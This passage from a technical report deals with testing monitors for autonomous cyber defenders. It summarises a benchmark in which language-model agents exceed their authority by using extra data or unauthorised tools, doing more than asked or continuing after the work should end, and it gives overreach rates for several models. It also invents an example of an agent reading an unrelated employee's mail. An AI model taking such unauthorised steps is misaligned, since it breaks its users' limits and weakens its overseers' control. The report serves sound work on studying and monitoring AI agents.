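The lessons about testing probably also apply to cyber defenders. Owners should set thresholds before the test, report false alarms separately for each kind of harmless activity, and try the monitor on a second network. They should also include actions and machine types that the baseline lacks, and report the share of decisions that involve them. A simple word-count detector is a useful check for artefacts. If every seeded fault in a test starts at step 50, a learned monitor could score well by recognising late steps. *RESCUE* warns of a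 similar artefact in its data, where all 262 failures ran for exactly 220 steps.

The numbers do not carry over to autonomous cyber defenders. Policy drift needs no attacker and may leave no suspicious text. A defender trained by reinforcement learning has a fixed list of actions, so new "tools" appear only when its owners add an action or a machine. AlignmentCheck's question about the user's request also has no direct equivalent for such a defender, although it could suit a language-model defender with written instructions. None of the tests used an attacker who adapted to the detector, and an attacker who knows how it works may keep behaviour within the baseline.

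### Test cases for an agent that exceeds its authority

Seeded faults usually start at a definite moment, but an agent can also exceed its authority gradually while doing a legitimate task. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks to test for this. Each has a permitted way to finish and several tempting shortcuts that the agent is not authorised to take. The shortcuts involve using extra data or unauthorised tools, doing more than the user requested, or continuing after the work should have ended.

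A language model designed each task, with at least five points where the agent might take an unauthorised step. At each point, the result of a permitted step contained a detail that made the unauthorised step look useful, without telling the agent to take it. The program then built a working environment, and two other models attempted the task four times each. It accepted the task if at least one attempt made all the required tool calls and at least two of the eight included an unauthorised step. Otherwise it revised the task, for up to three rounds in total. Nearly half the tasks still failed and went to human reviewers.

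Cao and colleagues then tested 13 models. These five show the range.

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs that exceeded authority | Tasks completed within authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

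More capable models tended to exceed their authority more often, although Llama-4-Maverick's rate was low partly because it completed few tasks. The overreach was usually avoidable, since on 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task within authority. On the 43 security tasks, the models exceeded their authority in 41% of runs. Making Qwen3.6-35B-A3B plan before acting cut its rate from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that stayed within authority, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

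These rates do not estimate how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary work, because the program selected tasks on which models did so. One of the two models used for the selection, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also has the highest rate in the results. The tasks themselves need checking, since a person audited 20 of them and only 12 passed every test. The permitted route was sound in 14 of the 20.

The benchmark would be most useful for testing rules and sequence monitors. Authorization drift differs from policy drift. The models' policies stayed the same throughout, and each model's rate varied little between repeated runs, so a baseline recorded from such an agent would already include the overreach.

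An owner could write similar incident-response cases for a language-model defender. In an invented example, an agent told to clean one infected laptop might first read an unrelated employee's mail, then isolate neighbouring machines, and later keep searching after staff have closed the case. In the published runs, too, unauthorised data access tended to come early, while wider tasks and continued activity came later. The test should therefore record how many unauthorised steps precede the alert. Runs that finish the same task within authority make good harmless examples, because the monitor can't tell them from the overreaching runs by subject. However, the list of shortcuts will be incomplete, and the benchmark's own scoring misses any overreach its designers did not anticipate.

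### Checks on a running monitor

A monitor that passes in a simulator can still fail on a live network. The following checks are based on engineering judgement, not on experiments with cyber defenders.

In shadow running, the monitor scores live activity, but its alerts go only to the people testing it and cannot restrict the defender. Abbasi and colleagues likewise advise checking a detector's threshold on local traffic before trusting its alerts. Testers can spot a badly wrong threshold quickly, but they need much longer to show that false alerts are rare, because two weeks without an alert is still consistent with a rate of one false alert about every five days.

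Scheduled test alerts check the whole route from a log record to a response. The marked abnormal records described earlier should pass through the normal log feed, with the mark hidden from the monitor. Otherwise, the monitor might respond to the mark and miss a real fault of the same kind. Owners can rotate the tests so that each monitor is tested on the type of fault it is meant to detect. About once a month, they could let a test alert reach the on-call engineer and record how long the engineer takes to answer. On a practice network, they can check that a restriction changes the defender's permissions.

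An alive signal is a message that the monitor sends to a separate system at regular intervals, such as every minute. If three messages fail to arrive, that system alerts staff. The message should include the time of the latest record the monitor scored and the total number scored, because a program can keep running after its log feed has stopped. The separate system can compare that total with the number of decisions the defender made. Owners also need to decide in advance what the defender may do while the monitor is down. The restricted level described earlier would be a reasonable default.

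Each change to the policy, the network or the monitor can invalidate earlier test results.

| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Policy, prompt or blending rule | False alarms and every seeded change, after recording and approving a new baseline |
| Network, such as a new subnet | False alarms under the new conditions, and the changes that affect inputs and outcomes |
| Log format or sensors | Missing and delayed records, and saved records that the monitor used to score correctly |
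| The monitor's threshold or software | False alarms and every fault that the monitor used to catch |

The last row matters even when the adjustment seems harmless. If a new subnet causes false alarms, staff may raise the threshold until the alarms stop, and the monitor may then miss faults it used to catch. When Abbasi and colleagues reset their detectors' thresholds on 200 unlabelled runs from a new field, the detector that relied on tool order caught only 12–27% of the attacks.
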